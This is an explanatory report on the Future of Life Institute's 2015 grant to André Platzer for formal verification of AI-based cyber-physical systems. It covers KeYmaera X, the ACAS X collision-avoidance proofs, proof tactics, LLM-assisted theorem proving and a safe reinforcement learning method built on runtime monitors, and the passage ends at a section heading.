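# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant to André Platzer for verifying AI-based cyber-physical systems

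## What did the grant fund, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, recommended a $200,000 grant to André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. His project was titled "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". A cyber-physical system is one in which computer decisions control physical motion, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. Formal verification means proving mathematically that every possible behaviour of a modelled system meets a stated requirement, for instance that a car never hits the obstacle ahead of it. Researchers could already produce such proofs, even for parts of a real aircraft system, but each one took experts a great deal of work. Platzer proposed to reduce that work and to prepare the method for machines that use artificial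 intelligence to make decisions.

Platzer had been building verification tools for about a decade. His curriculum vitae (Platzer, 2022) dates his theorem prover KeYmaera to 2006–2014. A theorem prover is software that helps build a mathematical proof and checks each step. Work on a successor, KeYmaera X, began in 2014, before the FLI grant.

### The award and the 2015 round

The grant came out of a competition. In January 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk responded with a pledge of $10 million. FLI announced the first winners on 1 July. According to the announcement, which Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reproduces, 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants would share about $7 million. Musk's donation supplied $6 million. The rest came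 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker whose staff had read the applications alongside FLI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that they expected promising proposals to go unfunded and added $1,186,000. (A later summary, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the round at $6.5 million.)

Platzer's share was a little under 3 per cent of the announced total, but his request was still fairly large for the round, since FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. The other winners included projects on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. Platzer's project dealt with the more immediate subject of cars, aircraft and robots that work around people.

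The Future of Life Institute's public entry for the award, *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems*, lists $200,000 as the "amount recommended" and gives no start or end date. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, says that FLI planned to pay the teams over three years and that most projects would start by September 2015. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, a progress report from September 2016, describes Platzer's first year and his plans for a second. The grant may therefore have run from autumn 2015 into 2017 or 2018, though this is an inference. *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 review by Platzer and his doctoral student Nathan Fulton, acknowledges the grant under number 2015-143867, from FLI's programme FLI-RFP-AI1, along with a grant from the US defence research agency DARPA.

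### Why testing falls short

No finite set of test runs can cover every case, because a car's speed, its distance from an obstacle and the moment its computer reacts all vary continuously. Fulton and Platzer consider it infeasible to show by testing, even statistically, that self-driving cars are safe, and they cite a RAND Corporation study of how many miles that would take.

Rare events add to the problem. Suppose a disturbance, such as a slick patch of road, has a 5 per cent chance of occurring at each decision the car makes. A short test may well miss it, but over a hundred independent decisions the chance of meeting it at least once is above 99 per cent. Fulton and Platzer therefore want a safety analysis to consider every outcome the model permits, however unlikely.

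A proof can cover infinitely many runs of a machine at once. It first requires a model of the machine and its surroundings, and the guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

### One formula, read aloud

Platzer writes such models as hybrid programs, which combine discrete control decisions with differential equations for motion. The language has only a few operations. A program can set a variable to a given or arbitrary value, choose between two courses of action, test a condition and abandon the run if it fails, repeat any number of times, and let time pass while variables follow a differential equation. The choices are nondeterministic, meaning the program does not fix which option the controller takes, so a proof has to hold for all of them.

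Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is Platzer's logic for stating and proving facts about these programs. If α is a hybrid program and φ is a condition, [α]φ, the form used for safety claims, means that φ holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one.

Fulton and Platzer's running example is a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. Without the disturbance term that they include, the claim looks like this:

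```
o − p > v²/(2B)  →
   [ ( ( (?clear; a := A)  ∪  a := −B );
       t := 0;
       {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )* ]  p < o
```

Here p is the car's position, v its speed, a its acceleration and o the obstacle's position. The positive constants A and B give the strength of the engine and the brakes, and T is the longest time between the controller's decisions. The formula means that if the gap to the obstacle is larger than the car's stopping distance, the car always stays short of the obstacle, however many times it repeats the cycle of accelerating (if the way is clear) or braking, and then moving for at most T seconds. The star after the closing parenthesis means repetition, and the condition v ≥ 0 keeps a braking car from rolling backwards.

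All the difficulty sits in the word "clear". It abbreviates this test:

```
o − p  >  vT + AT²/2  +  (v + AT)²/(2B)
```

The first two terms on the right are the distance the car covers while accelerating for T seconds. The last is the distance it then needs to stop from its new, higher speed. (The acceleration test in the paper's first example leaves out the obstacle's position o by mistake; the version in its runtime check includes it.)

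A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it first accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it travels 10.25 metres, reaches 21 m/s, and then needs 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres to stop. So it may accelerate only if the gap exceeds 54.35 metres. With a gap of 50 metres the car is safe, but the program allows it only to brake.

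This holds for every cycle because the margin, meaning the gap minus the current stopping distance, stays positive if it starts positive. While the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance v²/(2B) both shrink at v metres per second, so the margin stays constant. While the car accelerates, the margin falls, but the test has already ensured that it will still be positive after the full T seconds. As long as the margin is positive, the car has not reached the obstacle. Logicians call such a property an invariant, and finding one is often the creative part of a proof.

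The argument works for any positive A and B, any speed and any reaction time, because it doesn't depend on the specific numbers 20, 5 or 2. No programme of road tests could cover all those cases. The same argument handles disturbances by using more pessimistic figures. For example, if a slope or a gust can weaken the braking by up to 1 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 40 metres to 50.

This example is small enough to prove by hand. In general, proving such formulas is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. People have to supply part of each proof themselves, with help from the software.

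### ACAS X and the price of a proof

Platzer's proposal based its argument on one large case, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's successor to TCAS, the collision warning system that large passenger aircraft carry. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, to descend, or not to do one of these. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, which the FAA's designers define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The advice is a last resort and leaves little time to act, which is why Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in a later study of the system, want the manoeuvres proved safe in advance.

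ACAS X takes its advice from a precomputed table. Its designers modelled how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn, with a probability for each, and set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. An optimiser used this model to compute a score for every possible advisory in every situation listed in the table. In flight, the software interpolates between neighbouring entries and picks the advisory with the best score. The proposal classes ACAS X as an "AI-intensive" system because it makes decisions this way, although it does not learn during flight.

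Such a table is hard to check. Its entries cover 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, angle and previous advice. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues point out that the usual way of testing software, trying each path through the program, is hopeless here because most of the crucial decisions come from interpolating data, not from branches in the code.

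In the original study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, including Platzer, therefore left the table aside at first. They asked a purely geometric question: given a piece of advice, where can the other aircraft be so that following the advice rules out a near collision? For example, a pilot descending at 1,500 feet per minute might be told to climb at that rate or more. If she pulls up at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the minimum the model requires, her aircraft still sinks about another 39 feet before it begins to rise. The bottom of the puck dips to about 139 feet below her starting height. She may climb harder than required, so everything above this path counts as dangerous. An intruder is safe if it stays to the side of the puck, or below it, at every point along the path.

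The researchers used such constructions to derive a "safe region" for each type of advice. They proved in KeYmaera that if every advisory respects its safe region, no near collision ever happens in the model, however often the advice changes. The dL formula they proved has the same form as the one for the car. They also extended the result to cover pilots who react late, and generalized it from head-on encounters to three dimensions.

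Jeannin and colleagues then checked the table. Because the safe regions are explicit formulas, checking an entry takes a little arithmetic and no simulation of future flight paths. Assuming a pilot who reacts after three seconds, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3 per cent of the entries), in which ACAS X gave advice outside the safe region although a provably safe alternative existed. The remaining 97.7 per cent includes both entries with safe advice and entries for which no available advice was provably safe, so it is not a safety score.

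In one counterexample the method found, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending just as fast. If neither changed course, they would pass with roughly 1,000 feet between them. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would level off into the path of the descending aircraft, leading to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the fault largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began improving that component. A longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports that the designers had also found this type of behaviour independently through simulation.

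Many of the counterexamples were less alarming than this. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, whereas the first proofs assumed that a pilot follows one advisory forever. When the 2016 paper allowed for a later correction, the count fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The analysis is also limited because the model has both aircraft flying straight, with their positions known exactly, and the comparison covers the table's listed points but not the values in between. Jeannin and colleagues proved that the regions are safe, so they call the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

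FLI did not fund any of this work. All three papers credit the FAA and the US National Science Foundation, and the proposal presents the ACAS X analysis as a past success of KeYmaera.

It also says that the success took "non-negligible effort". According to the 2016 paper, most of the work on the proofs, which were done in the new KeYmaera X, was simplifying arithmetic. The standard procedure for deciding such formulas becomes extremely slow as the number of variables grows, and here there were 18. The researchers also needed two descriptions of every safe region, one convenient for the proof and one for checking the table. Software could in theory have derived the second from the first, but not in a reasonable time, so they worked it out by hand and proved that the two agreed. Comparing the regions with the table took eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core machines.

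Platzer argued that the effort was worthwhile for ACAS X because a single analysis applies to a system used around the world. Makers of warehouse robots or driver-assistance features don't have that scale, and will skip the proof if it takes a team of specialists. This is why the project's title includes the word "faster". The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that effort is the main thing keeping engineers from using proofs, and the abstract gives no estimate of that effort or target for reducing it.

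### Flexibility against predictability

AI adds a difficulty that would remain even if proofs took less work. Simple systems are easier to prove safe. The car's controller had two options and one test, so a few lines of reasoning could cover everything it might ever do. Engineers turn to AI to cope with situations nobody listed beforehand, and this flexibility makes it hard to predict what the system will do. Platzer told FLI's interviewer that the simplicity behind predictable safety is "somewhat at odds with the flexibility" that AI needs (Creighton, 2018, *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*). He did not think that designers could avoid this problem by keeping their machines simple, since a car has to respond sensibly to whatever it meets on the road.

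The proposal sought safety rather than perfect performance. According to its summary, nobody can guarantee that a system will always perform well in an uncertain world, but a good design stays safe when its performance drops. For example, a car that brakes too early and annoys its passengers has performed badly but stayed safe. Proving safety in this sense requires much less than proving good driving, and the car formula already reflects this because it specifies only when the car must not accelerate, not when it should.

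The ACAS X work had partly taken this approach. The safe regions did not depend on how the optimiser had filled in the table, so they remained valid when the designers issued a new version. Jeannin and colleagues also suggested checking each piece of advice against the regions in flight and replacing it where necessary. This was one of three options under discussion with the ACAS X developers in 2015. The FLI proposal did not commit Platzer to a mechanism. Its abstract includes a reference to "additional challenges" that AI brings, but no mention of learning.

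## How did the project try to make safety proofs faster?

In its first year, the project worked mainly on the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Proofs about hybrid programs needed people to find the invariants, such as the car's positive margin, and to simplify the remaining arithmetic until a computer could finish it.

### Why the proofs need people

No general method exists for finding invariants. Safety claims about hybrid systems are not even "semidecidable", which means that no program can confirm every true claim, however long it runs. Mitsch and Platzer write in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017) that human insight matters most for loops and for differential equations without usable solutions.

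Solvers can always settle the arithmetic in principle, but often too slowly to be useful, as the ACAS X researchers had found. Mitsch and Platzer note that the running time of practical solvers grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. A quantity that grows like 2^(2ⁿ), for example, goes from 256 at n = 3 to more than four billion at n = 5. A person who can see which assumptions matter may make an impossibly slow calculation quick by discarding the rest.

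### A small trusted core

Platzer's group built KeYmaera X to separate the code that searches for a proof from the code that guarantees it. Platzer told Creighton that the correctness of a result in the old KeYmaera depended on some 66,000 lines of code. He put the figure for KeYmaera X at about 2,000, and a 2017 paper from his group gives about 1,700. The program as a whole did not shrink, but a mistake outside this trusted core can no longer make a false theorem look proved. It can only waste time or make a proof attempt fail.

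The core consists mainly of a list of axioms (49 in the 2015 version) and a few rules for using them. One axiom covers a choice between two programs:

```
[a ∪ b]P  ↔  [a]P ∧ [b]P
```

Under one axiom, a condition P holds after every run of the program "a or b" exactly when it holds after every run of a and after every run of b. To apply the axiom, the core substitutes specific programs for a and b and a specific condition for P.

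The core has to reject substitutions that would lead to false conclusions. Fulton and Platzer, in *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016), give the example of the axiom p → [a]p, which means that a true condition stays true after a program runs if the condition does not depend on anything the program changes. If a prover let x ≥ 0 replace p and x := x − 1 replace a, it would wrongly prove that a non-negative number stays non-negative after 1 is subtracted. One rule checks substitutions into all the axioms, which helps to keep the core short.

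Only the core can issue the certificate that marks a formula as proved. A tactic, a small program that builds part of a proof, must use the core to carry out each step. Tactics can therefore try steps that are valid only in the usual cases and rely on the core to catch the exceptions, as Mitsch and Platzer describe. Platzer called such automation "courageous" because it has this safety net. Users of the old KeYmaera could add their own proof rules, but each one added to the code that everyone had to trust.

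The line count leaves out the outside solvers, such as Mathematica, that KeYmaera X uses for arithmetic. The prover accepts their answers, so a bug in a solver could still let a false theorem through. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, who introduced the prover in *KeYmaera X* (2015), explain that it stores each arithmetic fact separately so that a second solver can check it. Other methods produce checkable evidence for arithmetic, but they are slower than the outside solvers. In *Formally verified differential dynamic logic* (2017), Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues proved the prover's logic sound in two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq. Their result covers the theory behind the core but not the code that implements it.

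FLI did not fund this design. The 2015 paper credits the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a European grant. It also reports that KeYmaera X automated the roughly 60 per cent of proof steps that had been manual in one earlier case study, on generating runtime checks with ModelPlex. This is the closest thing to a measured saving, but the paper gives no figure for hours saved.

### Changing one part of a formula

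FLI's money did go into tactics for "contextual equivalence". The principle is that if two formulas are equivalent, one can replace the other anywhere, even deep inside a larger formula. Mitsch and Platzer show it on a small case:

```
y > 2  ∧  [x := 7] x > 5
```

This means that y is greater than 2 and that, once x has been set to 7, x is greater than 5. A prover that works only from the outside in must first split the "and" into two separate goals before it can deal with the assignment. With contextual equivalence, KeYmaera X first proves a small fact about the part it wants to change:

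```
[x := 7] x > 5  ↔  7 > 5
```

This is the axiom for assignments with 7 filled in. By a general rule, if P ↔ Q, then C{P} ↔ C{Q}, where C is whatever surrounds the part being replaced. The original formula therefore becomes y > 2 ∧ 7 > 5 without any splitting.

The gain is trivial in this example, but in a long proof early splitting creates many branches, and the user may have to repeat the same simplification in each of them. Making the replacement before the split avoids this repetition. According to Kumar, Platzer's team concluded from the ACAS X proof that this kind of reasoning was crucial for large systems. They also added tactics for cases where only an implication holds. For instance, to prove y > 2 ∧ 7 > 5, it is enough to prove y > 3 ∧ 7 > 5.

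In the prover's web interface, a user can click on any part of a formula, and KeYmaera X searches for an axiom that matches its form. It carries out the supporting steps in the background and displays only the result. The rule was already in the 2015 prover, so the grant's contribution was to make it convenient to use. Mitsch and Platzer's paper on the interface credits only DARPA.

### Bellerophon and the skydiver

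The main paper on proof automation from the grant, *Bellerophon* (2017) by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, presents a language for writing tactics, also called Bellerophon. The paper acknowledges FLI alongside NSF and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The language lets a user run tactics in sequence, try an alternative if one fails, repeat a tactic, or assign different tactics to different parts of a proof. It includes a library of ready-made tactics for differential equations.

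The paper demonstrates all this on a skydiver who must land at a safe speed. Her height is x and her velocity is v, which is negative because she is falling. Gravity accelerates her downwards at g, and air resistance accelerates her upwards at r·v². The drag coefficient r has the value a when the parachute is closed and a larger value, p, when it is open.

```
( ( ?(r = a ∧ v − g·T > −√(g/p))  ∪  r := p );
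    t := 0;
    {x′ = v, v′ = r·v² − g  &  x ≥ 0 ∧ v < 0 ∧ t ≤ T} )*
```

In each cycle, she either opens the parachute or, if the test allows it, keeps it closed. She then falls for at most T seconds. The claim to prove is that whenever she reaches the ground (x = 0), her speed is at most a given safe landing speed.

The expression √(g/p) is her terminal speed under the open parachute, at which drag balances gravity. With g = 10 and p = 0.4 it is 5 m/s, and the model assumes that the safe landing speed is higher. Suppose she is falling at 3 m/s and decides every tenth of a second. By her next decision she can be falling at no more than 4 m/s, so she may wait. The model is not very realistic, since with these numbers she has to open the parachute within about half a second of jumping. Fulton and colleagues designed it to show the typical difficulties of such proofs in a few lines.

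The central part of the invariant, which they call J, is v > −√(g/p), meaning that she always falls more slowly than the open parachute's terminal speed. The rest of J records simple facts, such as that g is positive. The proof opens with one line of Bellerophon:

```
implyR(1); loop(J, 1); <(QE, QE, unfold)
```

The first command turns the starting conditions into assumptions. The `loop` command then creates three goals: J is true at the start, J guarantees a safe landing, and one cycle of the loop preserves J. `QE` sends the first two goals to an arithmetic solver, which proves them immediately. `unfold` splits the third goal into two cases, one with the parachute closed and one with it open.

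While the parachute is closed, drag can only slow her fall. If her velocity at the start of the cycle was v₀, then

```
v  ≥  v₀ − g·t  ≥  v₀ − g·T  >  −√(g/p)
```

The user supplies these inequalities one by one, and the library proves each. The only step left is to conclude that the first quantity is greater than the last. This is obvious to a person, but the solver needed at least 15 minutes on a 32-core machine. To avoid this delay, the user first proves that A ≥ B ≥ C > D implies A > D for any four numbers, then substitutes the quantities from the chain.

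The case with the open parachute is the hard one. The standard technique, differential induction, works when the motion never pushes the system towards the boundary of the invariant, but here it always does. A skydiver falling at 3 m/s under her parachute speeds up towards her terminal speed of 5 m/s, so the margin v + √(g/p) keeps shrinking. The margin never reaches zero because her acceleration fades as she nears that speed, but differential induction alone is not enough to prove that.

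Fulton and colleagues solve this by adding a "differential ghost", an extra variable y with no physical meaning. They make y grow at the rate that keeps y²(v + c) equal to 1, where c is √(g/p) and v + c is the margin. At 3 m/s the margin is 2 and y² is ½, and at 4.5 m/s the margin is ½ and y² is 2. Because y² can't be negative, the margin must be positive as long as the product is 1, which is what they wanted to prove.

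The calculation is short. With the parachute open, the margin changes at the rate p·v² − g, which equals p(v − c)(v + c). If y′ = −½·p·(v − c)·y, then

```
(y²(v + c))′  =  2y·y′·(v + c) + y²·(v + c)′
              =  −p(v − c)·y²(v + c) + p(v − c)·y²(v + c)  =  0
```

The product never changes, so differential induction now works. In slightly simplified notation, the tactic that closes the case is:

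```
dG(y′ = −½·p·(v − c)·y,   p > 0 ∧ g > 0 ∧ y²·(v + c) = 1);
dI; QE
```

`dG` adds the ghost and restates the goal, `dI` does the differentiation, and `QE` finishes the arithmetic. (The paper prints the ghost's equation without the final factor y, but the terms cancel only if it is there.)

One use of `dI` often runs hundreds of steps in the core. The library can also find the ghost automatically in many cases, including this one. Fulton and colleagues recommend that users supply the invariants as hints, run a general search tactic called `master`, and then help with any remaining arithmetic. This removes much of the routine work, and users can apply a tactic from one proof to similar problems. Fulton and colleagues do not measure how much time this saves.

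### Proofs as objects

When KeYmaera X finishes a proof, its certificate shows that the core accepted the theorem but does not record how it was proved. Rerunning the tactic would repeat the whole search. Fulton and Platzer presented their logic of proofs at the 2016 conference on Certified Programs and Proofs, and wrote on one of their slides that "Tactics are not proofs." The logic adds formulas of the form e : φ, which means "e is a proof of φ". The proof e is text that someone else can store, send or check.

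Their worked example is the claim that if x becomes either 0 or 1, it is not negative:

```
claim:   [x := 0 ∪ x := 1] x ≥ 0
proof:   σ₁i[∪] •← ( (σ₂i[:=] •← j0≥0)  ∧  (σ₃i[:=] •← j1≥0) )
```

Here i marks an axiom, j an arithmetic fact, σ a substitution, and •← the use of an equivalence from right to left. Read from the inside out, the proof first uses the fact 0 ≥ 0 and the assignment axiom to get [x := 0] x ≥ 0. It gets [x := 1] x ≥ 0 from 1 ≥ 0 in the same way, and the choice axiom then combines the two results into the claim. Arithmetic facts have their own label, so a reader can find every place where the proof depends on an outside solver.

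Fulton and Platzer proved that whenever e : φ holds in the new logic, φ has an ordinary proof in dL. They build the dL proof by working through e piece by piece. A checker can do the same, using the existing core to perform each step, so they could add one to KeYmaera X without changing the core. The paper acknowledges NSF, the US Department of Transportation and the FLI grant.

This work sped up proofs less than the tactics did. It lets a colleague reuse a result without repeating a slow search or accepting the result unchecked, but in 2016 users still had to write the proof terms by hand, which is impractical for large proofs. A later project added a tool that exports them automatically. Bohrer's *KeYmaera X Verification* reports that this exporter and a verified checker have since handled safety proofs of complete systems.

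### Progress by September 2016

According to the progress account FLI published after the first year, the grant supported the first public release of KeYmaera X's source code, under a free licence. Kumar also describes a tutorial at the CPS Week conference and another accepted elsewhere. Platzer switched his undergraduate course, "Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems", to the new prover and invited industry experts to judge the final projects. His team watched where students struggled and changed the software accordingly.

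The team had tried the new tactics on parts of the existing ACAS X proof. This could have shown directly whether proofs now took less work, but the account calls the evaluation partial and gives no before-and-after figures. Mitsch and Platzer wrote a few months later that their user experiments were "yet to be conducted" and that their evidence was anecdotal. The tools very probably made proofs easier, but neither Mitsch and Platzer nor the two papers that acknowledge FLI give a measured reduction in time or effort.

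For the second year, the team planned to build models of AI-based systems and write search procedures suited to them. They also wanted to generate working code from verified controllers and test it on real machines. Bohrer, Platzer and others later built a system that turns verified controllers into machine code. Bohrer's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes tests on a small ground robot and in a simulator.

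### The cost of proof in 2026

Since then, language models have reduced the effort needed to produce proofs much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person could review that much text, so confidence in the result has to come from mechanical checking.

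According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 specified ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the processor and operating system. They also concern ordinary software, with no differential equations for physical motion.

The closest evidence for KeYmaera X comes from Platzer and his collaborators. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Bellerophon tactics. The model analyses the problem and proposes a tactic, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. Its mistakes waste only time and money, because KeYmaera X's core still checks every step.

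The researchers tested this on five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear plant's cooling system. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them. GPT-5 solved two when given a full list of its earlier attempts and all five when it worked from its summaries, within a limit of eight runs and $24 in model fees. A human expert had needed three days to solve the cooling problem.

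In another problem, a forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers indefinitely, but can add animals only at unpredictable times. The solution is to bring both populations up to the level at which they balance each other and stop changing. This works as long as neither has grown past that level, so the proof uses that condition as the invariant. Differential induction did not immediately apply to the balance point, so the proof needed a less common rule. GPT-5 produced a complete 49-line proof.

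In the skydiver proof, people had to do these jobs themselves, finding the invariant and choosing the right technique for the equations. Five problems picked by the researchers are a small sample, and the three-day figure is an anecdote, but this is much stronger evidence than anything from the grant period that proofs now take less work. People still had to write the models. GPT-5 proved that the forest department's plan works if the populations follow the textbook equations, but people need observations from the forest to check whether they do.

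## How can a safety proof limit what a learning system does?

The proof for the car on the straight road shows when the car may accelerate, but not when it should. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer let a learning program make that choice. Their method, Justified Speculative Control (JSC), restricts the program to proven-safe actions while the observed motion fits the model used in the proof. They acknowledge the FLI grant and two NSF grants.

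### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. For a car that follows another, the designer might set a small reward for each second at a good distance and a large penalty for a collision. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state.

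JSC works with any algorithm of this kind. Fulton and Platzer's experiments use a simple one, Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. After every step, the program moves the relevant entry towards

```
reward received  +  γ · (best entry for the next state)
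```

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes one step later is worth 9 now. The program needs only experience to do this, not a model of the world.

A program that learns purely by trial has to hit the car ahead, usually many times, before it learns to avoid collisions. A large penalty for collisions makes them rarer in the finished policy but does not rule them out.

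JSC leaves the learner unverified and checks each action before the machine carries it out. Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that if the whole learned policy were written into a hybrid program to prove it safe, the program would quickly become too large to handle, as it would have for the ACAS X table.

### Two checks from one model

The checks come from ModelPlex, the part of KeYmaera X that turns a verified model into tests that can run while the system operates. ModelPlex starts from a formula of the ⟨α⟩ kind, which is true if at least one run of the model leads from the earlier readings to the later ones. KeYmaera X then simplifies the formula until only arithmetic on the readings remains, and proves that the arithmetic is correct.

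The controller monitor checks decisions. For the car in the first section, with a plus sign marking values just after the decision, it looks like this (leaving out the clock):

```
( (a⁺ = A ∧ clear)  ∨  a⁺ = −B )  ∧  p⁺ = p  ∧  v⁺ = v  ∧  o⁺ = o
```

The part in brackets restates the controller's two options. The remaining conditions prevent the controller from changing anything else, because a decision alone cannot move the car or the obstacle.

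The model monitor also checks the motion that follows. Its additional conditions come from solving the differential equations for the t seconds that have passed:

```
v⁺ = v + a·t   ∧   p⁺ = p + v·t + a·t²/2   ∧   v⁺ ≥ 0   ∧   0 ≤ t ≤ T
```

A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² for half a second should slow to 17.5 m/s and travel 9.375 metres. If the sensors show 18.5 m/s, the brakes are weaker than the model assumes and the check fails. No real car would match these equations exactly, so a usable model has to allow for some disturbance, as the version in Fulton and Platzer's 2018 review does.

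Platzer uses a bouncing ball to show why the motion needs checking. KeYmaera X can prove that the ball never rises above its starting height, in a model where it leaves the ground as fast as it hits it. A real ball might land at 4 m/s and rebound at 3 m/s, which violates the monitors. The theorem, though correct, doesn't apply to that ball.

### The algorithm

JSC inserts both monitors into an ordinary learning loop. In the listing, MM is the model monitor and CM the controller monitor, while `choose` and `update` belong to whatever learning algorithm the designer has picked:

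```
prev := curr := starting state;   act := nothing
repeat until the run ends:
    if MM(prev, act, curr)
        act := choose from the actions a that pass CM(a, curr)
    else
        act := choose from all actions
    prev := curr
    curr := the state that follows act
    update(prev, act, curr)
```

On the first pass nothing has moved, so the model monitor's check succeeds. The program removes every action that fails the controller monitor, and the learner chooses from the rest. The car moves, and the learner updates its table. On the next pass the model monitor compares the last two states. If the motion fits the model, the learner again chooses only from the safe actions; otherwise, it can choose any action.

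Fulton and Platzer lift the restriction when the observed motion doesn't fit the model, because the proof then no longer applies and nothing guarantees that the "safe" actions are still safe. In an example from their conference slides, an action that should have been safe ends in a crash with an obstacle missing from the model. Turning, which the model might have ruled out, could be the better choice. The "justified speculation" in the method's name refers to this freedom to try other actions. The restriction returns once the learner has taken an action that the model allows and the resulting motion fits the model.

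The listing assumes that at least one action always passes the controller monitor. The car in the first section meets this condition because it is always allowed to brake.

### What the theorem guarantees

Fulton and Platzer prove that a system under JSC stays safe throughout learning, given four assumptions. The safety specification, init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe, must be valid, where "ctrl" is the control decision and "plant" the motion. The system must start in a state that satisfies "init". The learner must be able to observe the entire state. Finally, the model must be accurate, which they define as follows for every state s and action u:

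```
if (s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦ctrl⟧   then   (u(s), E(u, s)) ∈ ⟦plant⟧
```

Here ⟦ctrl⟧ is the set of all before-and-after pairs of states that a decision in the model can produce, and ⟦plant⟧ is the corresponding set for motion. The state just after the decision is u(s), and E(u, s) is the state the environment then moves to. In words, whenever the controller makes a decision that the model allows, the differential equations must allow the motion that follows.

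The proof relies on an invariant, such as the car's margin staying positive. The invariant holds at the start. In each cycle, the controller monitor allows only decisions that are in the model, and the model's accuracy ensures that the motion is in the model too. The safety proof therefore covers the whole cycle, so if the invariant holds at the beginning, it still holds at the end. Because the motion fits the model, the model monitor's check passes, and the next choice is also limited to safe actions. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

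This argument does not depend on the rewards or on how well the program learns. The guarantee applies from the first random trial, and it would also apply to a neural network. It also covers a policy that engineers extract after training, as long as they supply a fallback policy known to be safe.

The proof is short, but its assumptions are hard to meet. ModelPlex sometimes produces a conservative monitor that rejects motion the model allows. If a failed check triggers emergency braking, such a false alarm only makes the ride less comfortable. In JSC, it lets the learning system take any action, so the safety argument also needs a model monitor without false alarms. The model monitor can check only past motion, so passing the check doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate for the next half second. Real sensors also never measure the entire state exactly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018)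 extend ModelPlex to this case in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, but the JSC theorem assumes full observation.

Engineers could instead let the program train freely in a simulator and add the monitors only when it goes into use. Platzer considers this simpler but expects worse performance, because the program would have trained without anything blocking its actions. Monitors during training also give earlier feedback, since they flag an action as soon as it makes an accident possible. But a program trained with monitors can come to rely on them too heavily, and it learns nothing about situations outside the safe region. Platzer suggests allowing some unrestricted exploration in simulation to make up for this.

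### The car-following rule

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. Their model uses only the gap between the cars, rpos, and their relative velocity, rvel, which is negative when the gap is shrinking. The following car can drop back with relative acceleration A, close in with −B, or hold its relative velocity. It may always drop back, and it may hold only if rvel is zero. It may close in only if

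```
rpos − (rvel − B·T)²/(2A) + rvel·T − B·T²/2  ≥  0
```

Suppose A and B are both 2 m/s², the car decides once a second (T = 1), and the gap is shrinking at 4 m/s. If the car closes in for one second, the gap shrinks by 4 + 1 = 5 metres and the relative velocity reaches −6 m/s. If it then drops back, the gap shrinks by another 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 metres before the approach stops. With a gap of 15 metres, the test gives 15 − 9 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the car may close in further. With a gap of 12 metres, the result is −2, so the car may only drop back. If it closed in anyway, it would hit the leading car at a relative speed of about 2.8 m/s, however hard it braked after that second.

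The rule contains no requirement to keep up. As Fulton and Platzer point out, a car that always drops back obeys it.

### Results in simulation

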